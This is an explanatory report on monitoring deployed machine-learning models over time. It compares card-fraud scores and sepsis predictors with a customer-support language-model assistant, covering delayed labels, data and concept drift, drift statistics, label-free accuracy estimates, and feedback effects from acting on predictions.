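# Can generative AI models in long-term use be monitored as reliably as conventional models?

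## What does it mean to monitor a deployed model reliably?

Model monitoring means measuring a machine-learning model after people have begun to rely on it, to find out whether it still does its job. Testing before release is not enough to show this, because customers, criminals, company rules and the surrounding software keep changing afterwards. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement as monitoring once a system is at least partly in operation. They distinguish functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended, from operational monitoring, which checks whether it delivers consistent service.

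A conventional model, such as one that scores card payments for fraud, outputs a class, a score or a number that someone can later compare with what happened. A generative model, such as an assistant that answers customers' questions, produces open-ended output like text, code, images or a series of actions. An example month of operation for each introduces most of the terms used in monitoring.

### A month with a card-fraud score

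When someone pays online, the model takes about a tenth of a second to turn the amount, the device, the merchant and the card's recent history into a score. The payment company intervenes if the score is high enough, but it can't do so often because every intervention inconveniences honest customers. Ant International, a payments group, intervenes on 0.5% of traffic and lets the rest through, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

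Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome against which an output is checked. Here, it is whether the payment was fraudulent, which nobody knows when the model scores it. A cardholder who finds a strange payment on a statement complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank may reverse the payment, which is how Visa's *dispute resolution* page defines a dispute. The reversal reaches the merchant as a chargeback, and the merchant often records the payment as fraud. That record is a label, meaning a recorded piece of ground truth for one output, though an imperfect one. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) says the chargeback can take up to several weeks or months to follow the complaint, and advises caution in trusting the result.

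Han and colleagues measured how long chargebacks took to arrive for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks that had appeared by late October, 64% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. Suppose the month in question is June and chargebacks arrive at the same pace. On 30 June the company holds roughly two thirds of the chargebacks for payments made on the 1st, and a smaller share for later payments. It has to wait until the end of September to hold about 94% for the whole month. An honest payment never produces a chargeback, so the absence of one is weak evidence of honesty until the time for complaints has run out. Card issuers set a deadline for complaints, which, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out, puts an upper limit on the delay.

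Some labels come sooner, from investigators who follow up the alerts. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) examined a real fraud-detection system in which only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though most were blocked within a week to ten days. These quick labels are a skewed sample, because investigators mainly look where the system has raised an alert, and a fraud that raised none may go unlabelled for weeks until the cardholder notices it. If the company refuses a payment, no chargeback can follow, so it may never learn whether the customer was honest, however long it waits. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) states the general rule that if neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the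 model or on the true answer, an estimate from the available labels is merely out of date, but that otherwise it is biased.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time before the labels arrive the blind period. During this period the fraud team cannot observe performance directly, so it has to rely on proxy measures, such as the share of payments with a high score. If that share doubles overnight, something has changed, but the change may be harmless.

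### The same month with a support assistant

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant run by T-Tech, a technology company. It handles questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses by inviting friends. For each question, the assistant searches the programme's rules, looks up the customer's application and then replies, asks for clarification or hands over to a human operator. A trace is the record of the steps, tool calls and results in one such run.

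Ground truth for a reply is whether it was correct under the current rules and met the customer's need. No bank reports this afterwards, and a customer who was given the wrong date for a bonus may write again, complain to a friend or forget about it. A label exists only if somebody makes one, which costs money. At T-Tech, professional assessors read the conversation alongside the customer's records, and an error counts when at least three of five assessors put it in the same category. Few conversations anywhere are reviewed this way. Manual review typically covers less than 5% of interactions in contact centres, where the workers under review have traditionally been human, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026).

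Customer feedback is too sparse to fill this gap. In T-Tech's trial, 8.8% of the assistant's customers left a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

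T-Tech, the assistant's operator, also relies on proxies, and its blind period may never end. Its main proxy is the share of conversations that close without a human agent. In a randomised trial, this share rose from 63.3% with an older scripted bot to 80.8% with the new assistant. But Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that a closed conversation doesn't always mean a resolved problem, and the repeat-contact rate with the new assistant was 28.9% within 48 hours and 39.8% within five days. Satisfaction ratings were a worse guide. Assessors found errors in 25.9% of the old bot's conversations and 9.3% of the new assistant's, yet the average rating fell from 4.45 to 4.38, a difference that was not statistically significant. If ratings can miss an improvement of that size, they probably can't be trusted to reveal a decline.

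An operator can create more labels by keeping a fixed test set, a set of tasks that it reruns at intervals to see whether results change. It can also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. T-Tech did something close to both when it chose between candidate assistants, using 500 past conversations and a language model that flagged unsupported statements. Rerunning those 500 every month would show whether the assistant had changed on old questions, but not how it handles questions that customers began asking last week.

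### Normal service, worse answers

The dashboards that engineers use to monitor online services normally include some form of four "golden signals", according to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*. Cisco's *What are the Golden Signals?* lists them as latency (how long responses take), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). An error count can in principle include responses with the wrong content, but only if a program can recognise the content as wrong; otherwise, a false statement about a bonus looks like a success if it is fluent and delivered on time.

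T-Tech's first five weeks of live use illustrate how much operational measures can differ from assessments of accuracy. Every day, 95% of responses arrived within the 90-second limit, and the company recorded no operational incidents. Average satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 in each full week, and between 84% and 88% of conversations closed without an operator. None of these measures depended on whether a reply was true. Over part of the same period, assessors read 13,615 consultations and found errors in 1,644 of them, or 12.07%. Most of these errors may have been minor, since the figure covers errors of every kind.

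Probably nobody can say whether the rise from 9.3% in the trial to 12.07% is a decline in performance. Stoianov and colleagues warn that the mix of requests and the review samples may have differed between the two periods. The trial's review also covered only 747 interactions across both systems. If these were split about evenly, the 9.3% has a sampling error of around three percentage points either way, about as large as the gap between the two figures.

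The fraud score can also go wrong quietly, returning a valid number for every payment, on time, after thieves have learned which purchases score low. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such cases silent failures, in which the system stays available and its responses stay technically valid while their quality falls.

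### What can change

Four different things can change and make the answers worse.

| What changes | Card-fraud score | Support assistant | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The team installs a retrained version | A new language model replaces the old one | Regression, if quality falls |
| The software around the model | A payment form starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros | A faulty search tool stops returning the relevant rule | Regression, if quality falls |
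| The inputs | A holiday sale brings larger purchases and unfamiliar merchants | An advertising campaign brings questions from first-time customers | Data drift |
| The standard of a good answer | Thieves switch to purchases that used to be a sign of honest customers | The company shortens a deadline, so yesterday's correct reply is now false | Concept drift |

A regression is a fall in quality caused by a change to the model or to the system around it. If X is the input and Y is the correct output, data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs the model receives. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between an input and its correct output. Solozobov adds a third kind of drift, a change in P(Y), for instance when fraud becomes more common overall.

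The distinction matters because a team can observe X immediately but has to wait for Y. If the relation between them changes while the inputs look the same, no statistic computed from the inputs alone can reveal it. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and monitored the data with proxy measures. The measures caught every instance of drift that altered the inputs but missed the concept drift that didn't.

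On this one point, the support assistant may be easier to monitor. Thieves don't announce a new method, but a company knows when it has shortened a deadline. It can correct the assistant's documents the same day, although someone has to remember to do it.

In practice, changes also happen together. A new product brings new questions, new rules and a hurried edit to the assistant's instructions, perhaps in the same week. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model's own path from input to output, an agent's planning and tool use, the serving infrastructure, and the business application. A fault in one layer can first become visible in another.

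### Five criteria for comparing monitors

People can observe how well the fraud score performs, but only after a delay and with gaps. They can observe the assistant's performance directly in the conversations that somebody reviews, but otherwise have to rely on proxies.

A monitor's reliability depends partly on its statistical power, the chance that it detects a change of a given size. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 12% of conversations and assessors read a random 700 each month. If they compare one month with the next at the usual 5% significance level, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 17%, but they would usually miss a rise to 14%. With 13,600 reviews a month, they would have the same chance of detecting a rise to just over 13%. Changes in the rate of rare but serious errors are harder to detect. T-Tech's assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation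 segments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 1.6%, so the sample would be consistent with a true rate twice as high. Conventional models have this problem too. Confirmed frauds are rare among payments, for example, and the training data that Han and colleagues had for one digital-wallet business contained only 732 positive cases.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of outputs, between the start of a problem and the alarm. For the fraud score, it depends largely on when chargebacks arrive. For the assistant, it depends on how many conversations people read. If reviewers sample one conversation in twenty, they will first see a new fault on its twentieth occurrence, on average.

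**How often does the monitor raise false alarms?** The false alarm rate is how often a monitor reports a problem when there is none. It trades off against the previous two criteria, because a more sensitive threshold catches smaller changes sooner but also reacts to more noise. For example, a holiday sale can change the inputs to a fraud-scoring model enough to set off an alarm, even though the model still works well. Solozobov notes that such alarms reduce trust and can lead to needless retraining. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for testing separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance, which would at least keep the effects of a sale from being counted as a model failure.

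**Can the team find the cause?** Stoianov and colleagues construct two wrong answers that a customer could not tell apart. In one, the assistant promises a bonus within eight days, though no source supports the deadline. In the other, it finds a rule that a *status* updates within 96 hours and promises the *bonus* in that time. Only the trace shows that the first run lacked evidence and the second misread it, and these faults need different repairs. Diagnosis across a whole system remains weak for both generative and conventional models. Naveed and colleagues found no source that covered all the layers of a system.

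### A reliable monitor is not a reliable model

All five criteria describe the monitor rather than the quality of the model. In tests on that same digital-wallet business, Han and colleagues found that a model of an older, widely used type caught 4.3% of the recorded fraud when it could intervene on only 0.5% of payments. That is a poor result, but the company could measure it because it had the labels by then. If an assistant gave excellent advice to everyone but nobody ever checked its replies, its operator would have no means of knowing when the advice stopped being good.

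Judging whether a monitor is reliable requires evidence about the monitor itself, ideally a record of the real problems it caught, the real problems it missed and its false alarms. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate the monitoring in live production.

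## How are conventional models monitored, and how well does it work?

Teams monitor a conventional model by comparing its inputs, outputs and performance with those from a period when they had checked that it worked. Software can automate most of this, but performance can't be compared until labels are available.

### The standard procedure

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe monitoring as a series of comparisons between an older sample and a newer one. A team that works this way goes through five steps:

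1. It stores reference data, such as the validation set on which it tested the model before release.
2. It compares recent inputs with the reference inputs. To do so, it calculates a distance between the two distributions, δ(P_ref, P_cur), and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold ε.
3. It tracks the model's predictions in the same way, for example the share of payments with a high score or the model's average confidence.
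4. Once labels arrive, it scores the predictions against them and raises an alarm if performance has fallen below the validation result by more than a set margin.
5. If something has gone wrong, it looks for the cause, and may repair a data feed, move the alert threshold or retrain the model on recent data. A retrained model needs new reference data, so the cycle starts again.

Only the fourth step measures performance, which can mean discrimination or calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. It is usually summarized by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them fall ill. If everybody's risk doubles,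 the ranking can stay the same while every predicted probability is half what it should be. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination remained stable but calibration got worse, a problem that a hospital tracking only the AUC would have missed.

### The population stability index

For the second step, credit-scoring teams mostly use the population stability index (PSI), according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The team divides a variable into bins, such as payments below and above €50. If p is a bin's share of the reference data and q is its share of the recent data, then

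PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

where the sum runs over all the bins. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

Suppose the two bins each held 50% of payments in the reference data, and the split is now 60/40. The first bin contributes (0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.018. The second contributes (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.022. The PSI is the sum, about 0.04.

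A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. By this rule, the move to 60/40 is no substantial change. The split would have to reach about 66/34 to pass the first threshold and 74/26 to pass the second. The thresholds are conventions, and they vary. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

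A bigger weakness is that the rule ignores the number of cases and bins. A move from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a PSI of 0.04 whatever the sample size, though it could easily be chance with 100 payments in each sample and couldn't be with 100,000. When nothing has changed, sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the two sample sizes. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, that is 0.18, enough to count as a small change. With 100,000 cases in each, it is about 0.0002, so a real change could be hundreds of times larger than the noise and still fall below 0.1.

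Noise can also hide a change. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated loan applicants whose characteristics had shifted. One variable had an average PSI above 0.25, but its PSI fell below that threshold in 27.5% of the simulated datasets, where an analyst applying the rule would have missed the shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI, so a team can replace the rule of thumb with a test that has a known false alarm rate.

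Rare categories also cause trouble, because the PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in one of the samples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is more stable in such cases because it can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69).

The reference sample must also be large enough. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) proves that detecting a change of a given size with the desired power requires a minimum reference sample, no matter how much recent data is available. Just above that minimum, the test requires far more recent data. If both samples are equally noisy, the paper's formula implies that a reference sample twice the minimum size requires an equally large recent sample, while one only 10% above the minimum requires a recent sample ten times its own size.

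Teams can use many other tests, and some detect much more drift than others. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several over 30 simulated days, with and without artificial drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised few false alarms and detected up to 90% of the days with drift. A classifier trained to tell old data from new detected at most 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that can compare many variables at once, also raised very few false alarms, but with its default settings it detected almost no drift. A team that had not first tried it on artificial drift might wrongly conclude from the lack of alarms that its data had not drifted.

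### No drift, but worse predictions

Even a perfect test of the inputs would miss some failures. For example, a shop might hold 1,000 suspicious orders a month and use a simple model to sort them by delivery address. The model classifies an order as fraud if the address is new and as honest if the customer has used it before. In July, thieves learn to have goods sent to the customer's usual address and intercept the parcel.

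| Delivery address | Orders each month | Model's answer | Actual frauds in June | Actual frauds in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 500 | Fraud | 400 | 250 |
| Usual | 500 | Honest | 100 | 250 |

In June, the model classifies 400 orders in each row correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. In July, it classifies 250 in each row correctly, and its accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. This drop is due to pure concept drift. The split between new and usual addresses is still 50/50, so the PSI is exactly zero. The PSI of the model's predictions is also zero, since they depend only on the address. The total number of frauds is unchanged too.

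Dolin and colleagues argue for testing data and performance separately, in two stages. The first stage includes a test for concept drift, which requires labels. For the second, they propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ that the team chooses in advance. Without a margin, even a trivial fall would be statistically significant in a large enough sample. If the fall exceeds the margin, the team looks for the groups of patients it affects, because an average can hide a serious decline in a small group. Dolin and colleagues call these tests statistically valid because they have explicit error rates under stated assumptions. They also list unsolved problems, including how to run the tests with few labels and how to keep enough statistical power when a model has many input variables.

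### Estimating accuracy without labels

Since labels are slow or expensive to get, researchers have looked for ways to estimate performance from the inputs and the model alone. One way is to use the model's average confidence, which equals its expected accuracy if the model is well calibrated. For example, if a well-calibrated model is 95% confident about easy payments and 60% confident about hard ones, its expected accuracy is 91.5% when 90% of payments are easy. If the mix changes to half and half, the expected accuracy falls to 77.5%, and the team can calculate this the same day.

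But the estimate is only as accurate as the calibration. In the example of the suspicious orders, a model calibrated in June would be 80% confident in every answer and just as confident in July, so the estimated accuracy would stay at 80% while the real accuracy fell to 50%.

Another way is to compare two models' answers. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 10% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 10%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models can be wrong. For example, two models trained on the June orders would probably agree about nearly every order in July.

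No method that uses only unlabelled data can avoid these problems in general. Suppose a model answers yes or no to a set of unlabelled inputs. Its answers could all be correct or all be wrong, and the inputs, answers, confidence levels and disagreements with other models would be identical in both cases. Any method that uses only this information must therefore give the same accuracy estimate in both cases, and the estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

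A method can avoid this problem only by ruling out some of the possible worlds or by obtaining some labels. Assuming that there is no concept drift helps, but it may not be enough. If the new inputs are unlike anything in the training data, a method can't infer the correct answers from that data without a further assumption about how answers vary from one input to another.

Labeling a random sample of cases is often an easier way to detect a drop in accuracy. If the shop investigated 50 random orders in July, it should find about 25 correct answers instead of the usual 40, and it would almost certainly notice the difference.

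### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), one of the more careful methods based on disagreement. D3M is supposed to raise an alarm when a change in the inputs harms performance, but not when the change is harmless. It doesn't need the original training data after the model is released, which is useful where privacy rules restrict how long a hospital can keep patient records.

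Many models could have fitted the training data about equally well. They must give similar answers where training examples were plentiful, but they can differ elsewhere. If they differ unusually often on this month's inputs, the training data doesn't determine the answers to those inputs, and the deployed model may be getting them wrong.

The method works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The team trains a neural network whose last layer learns a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score for each class. The average prediction is what users see. Random draws from the distribution stand in for the other models that could have fitted the data.
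2. **Calibrate.** The team draws a batch of, say, 50 inputs from data that the model hasn't seen but that comes from the original population. It generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the batch, calculates how often each set disagrees with the deployed model, and keeps the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates from normal conditions.
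3. **Deploy.** The team collects 50 live inputs and calculates their maximum disagreement rate in the same way. If the result is among the top 10% of the 1,000 reference values, it raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, this should happen for about one batch in ten.

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version that gives yes-or-no answers and can search all the alternative models, which the practical version only samples. With enough training data, its false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, even if the inputs change harmlessly. With enough live inputs, it also detects harmful changes with high probability, provided that the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old. If it isn't, which can happen when the deployed model was poor to begin with, the method detects a real decline about as rarely as it raises a false alarm.

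The theory assumes that there is no concept drift, so D3M would offer no protection against the parcel thieves. It also assumes that the shift in the inputs is limited, so that no event's probability changes by more than some limit κ. This second assumption exposes a gap in the proof, which requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the original model's error, to conclude that real errors have increased. Disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and the condition is never met when there is any shift. A D3M alarm is therefore evidence that the training data no longer determines the answers, which is a good reason to collect labels, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

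Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where they knew the model performed worse on the new data. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm.

| Inputs per batch | Heart disease, new hospitals | Everyday photos, new collection | Cancer slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
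| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Detection within 200 unlabelled cases would be very useful, but D3M's results are noisy with small batches. Its detection rate on the heart-disease data falls when the batch grows from 10 to 20 cases, and at 20 the standard deviation between training runs is 28 percentage points, which is larger than the detection rate itself. At 50 cases, D3M flagged 69% of the heart-disease batches, while a simpler method that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones flagged 98%.

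The test procedure probably overstates D3M's performance as well. The method is sensitive to its settings, and the researchers chose the settings partly by how well they detected the decline. An operator can't do this for a failure that hasn't happened yet. The researchers also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10%, and reported detection rates for those runs only. An operator could copy this second step, since checking false alarms requires only normal data, but might have to discard several versions of the monitor before getting one that passes.

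It is also unclear how well the benchmark tests detection of slow decline. The three public datasets involve a switch to another hospital or another collection of photos, not the gradual ageing of a model in one place. The researchers also tested D3M over time on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model's performance barely fell in the years after training, and D3M correctly raised few alarms. To create a decline, the researchers had to train a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and apply it to groups that included patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. D3M detected that decline, but so did all the other methods. None of these tests required D3M to detect a real decline over time.

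### Do 91% of models get worse?

The share of conventional models that degrade over time is less certain than the often-quoted figure of 91% suggests. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the source of that figure. It paired four common types of machine-learning model with 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

The researchers simulated deployment of those models on historical records rather than studying them in real use. The records covered weather, flight delays, outpatient waiting times at a hospital, and share prices. Each time, they picked a random date, trained a model on data from the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later time. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training. Unlike a monitoring team, they did not retrain or repair the models as the models aged.

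The paper doesn't state how much worse a model had to get to count towards the 91%, so the figure could include small declines. The 128 combinations also aren't independent, since each dataset appears four times and 11 of the datasets are share prices from the same market. The study is good evidence that models often decline if nobody updates them, but 91% isn't an estimate of the share of deployed models that fail.

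The more useful finding from Vela and colleagues is that data can drift without making a model less accurate. On one weather dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. An alarm on the inputs would have been the same for both models, though only one needed attention. Some models kept a stable median error while their worst errors grew, which a team that tracked only averages would miss. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't explain failures and shouldn't be the trigger for retraining.

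Retraining on a fixed schedule, instead of waiting for a trigger, also has drawbacks. It needs a steady supply of recent labels. Training data that goes back too far may include outdated patterns, but data from too short a period may leave out a season. When Vela and colleagues trained a network on three months of weather data instead of a year, its errors varied much more over the year. According to Guan and colleagues, a model updated on new cases can also lose what it had learned about older ones, including rare diseases.

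Guan and colleagues also describe studies that tracked how models performed on particular medical tasks over years. In one, which used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed useful for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Another found strong evidence that models of cardiac surgery risk in the UK got worse between 2012 and 2019. Decline seems to be common, but its speed depends on the task and the model.

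### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform badly from the start without its users knowing. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A team led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan published the first large independent test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing and much worse than Epic had reported.

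Part of the gap came from how the two teams labeled sepsis cases. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two teams defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Later tests elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

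The study showed that the developer's figure was a poor guide to performance at another hospital. It didn't show that the model had got worse, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of model drift. This matters because standard monitoring looks for changes from a reference. A hospital that used its own first month of data as the reference would have found no change, even though the model was performing poorly.

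Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, clearly improved from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites, but it still produced many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

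The sites also differed a great deal. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set its at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, so a check at one hospital can't replace a check at another.

### When acting on a prediction changes the label

Suppose the sepsis model raises an alert, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record then shows a false alarm, even if the alert saved the patient's life. Collecting more labels won't solve this, because the treatment has changed the labels. A fraud team has a similar problem with payments it refuses.

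In a made-up example of this effect, a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on the alerts, 40 of those 100 patients would develop a complication, as would 10 of the other 900. The model's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 40%, and its sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, would be 40 out of 50, or 80%. But the alerts lead doctors to treat 50 more patients than before, which prevents 20 complications. Only 20 of the 100 alerts then appear correct, so the measured predictive value is 20% and the measured sensitivity is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Both measures fall even though the model hasn't changed, and they fall further the more complications the treatment prevents.

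*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found errors of this kind in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted such figures might withdraw a model that was helping patients.

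They propose a correction that adds back the complications the model has prevented. The hospital estimates how much treatment reduces the risk of the complication and multiplies this by the change in the treatment rate to find how many cases to add. In the example, an additional 5% of patients receive treatment. If treatment lowers their risk by 40 percentage points, the model has prevented complications in 2% of all patients, or 20 people. Adding them to the 20 correct alerts gives the true predictive value of 40%.

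The correction works well in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, so the hospital has to account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and it can't test whether it has succeeded. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients and measure the model's performance on them. This gives labels that the alerts haven't influenced, but it denies those patients a warning that may have become part of normal care.

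Interventions can make a model look better too. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then be counted as correct. They think the effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably when the new version was introduced and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

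van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a worse possibility. Imagine that a hospital gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die even sooner, the two groups become easier to tell apart, and the model's AUC stays high or rises. Monitoring would report a success while the model harmed patients.

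A rising AUC can accompany either benefit or harm, according to a proof for a simplified setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. The result depends on the old treatment policy and on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In the same setting, a model that stays calibrated, meaning its probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, hasn't changed any outcomes and so has been useless for decisions. A hospital can't tell from accuracy whether a model helps patients, so it has to compare their outcomes with and without the model.

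### Where practice stands

Monitoring methods are more advanced than their use in practice, at least in medicine, where most of this evidence comes from. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. They describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and call monitoring an unsolved challenge even for predictive models. The 9% is only a rough guide to how many tools are monitored, because plans may not be carried out and hospitals may monitor some tools without a plan from the manufacturer. But Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients.

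Research has a similar gap. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an October 2026 editorial, notes that most articles in its collection stopped before a prospective trial or shadow testing, in which a model runs on live data without influencing care. Naveed and colleagues' review found that few studies of monitoring reach live use either.

Even when someone finds a problem, the response can be slow. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of the Epic model, according to company figures, but more than 100 still used the first.

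## Why is less known about how generative models perform over months and years?

Researchers have tracked conventional models of acute kidney injury over nine years and models of cardiac surgery risk over seven. Nobody could track the language model GPT-5 for that long, because OpenAI released it in August 2025 and plans to shut it down on 11 December 2026.

Long-run evidence on generative models could be thin because their open-ended output is harder to measure or because fewer people have studied it. More research would help much less if the difficulty lies in the output itself. The two explanations also overlap, since people tend to avoid studying what is slow and expensive to measure.

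### How much research exists?

Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results for work on monitoring machine learning in production. They kept 60 of 7,186 records and found another 34 sources by following citations. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are grey literature, which includes preprints, blogs and product websites.

Generative AI appears in 50 of the sources, almost as many as the 51 that cover traditional machine learning. But 46 of the 50 are grey literature, and 33 are the websites of monitoring tools. These sites mostly describe what a product can do. One company claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and another reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. These figures indicate that customers use the tools, but don't measure how many real problems the tools caught or missed.

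Only nine of the 94 sources evaluate monitoring in live production, and at most five of those can concern generative models. Eight of the nine are academic publications, and the review includes only four academic publications on generative AI. The fifth would have to be the one non-academic source.

The counts probably make the neglect look worse than it is. Naveed and colleagues left out methods that researchers had tested only on benchmarks or in simulations, unless practitioners had developed or used them. That rule excludes much academic work on scoring language models. The grey literature includes some preprints with proper experiments, and a product website is unlikely to include a formal evaluation anyway. Still, benchmark studies wouldn't show whether a monitor works in a live service, where the evidence is missing.

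Monitoring of conventional models is also limited. Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift, even though conventional models often have the labels needed to measure it. So the difficulty of judging generative output can't fully explain the shortage of tests.

Much of the monitoring of generative models also serves purposes other than tracking quality over months. Naveed and colleagues found that sources on generative AI put more emphasis on real-time monitoring, including guardrails, which are programs that block unsafe requests or responses. A guardrail can work well without anyone comparing the model's answers from one month to the next.

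Rao and colleagues asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult at three workshops in April and May 2025, with experts from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 people from universities and industry. They also reviewed 87 papers. They list three barriers to checking whether a system continues to work as intended: detecting decline and drift, a lack of good ground-truth data, and the overhead of long-term tracking. Such tracking requires extra logging and a long observation period, but some effects of AI agents may be too delayed and spread out to notice without it.

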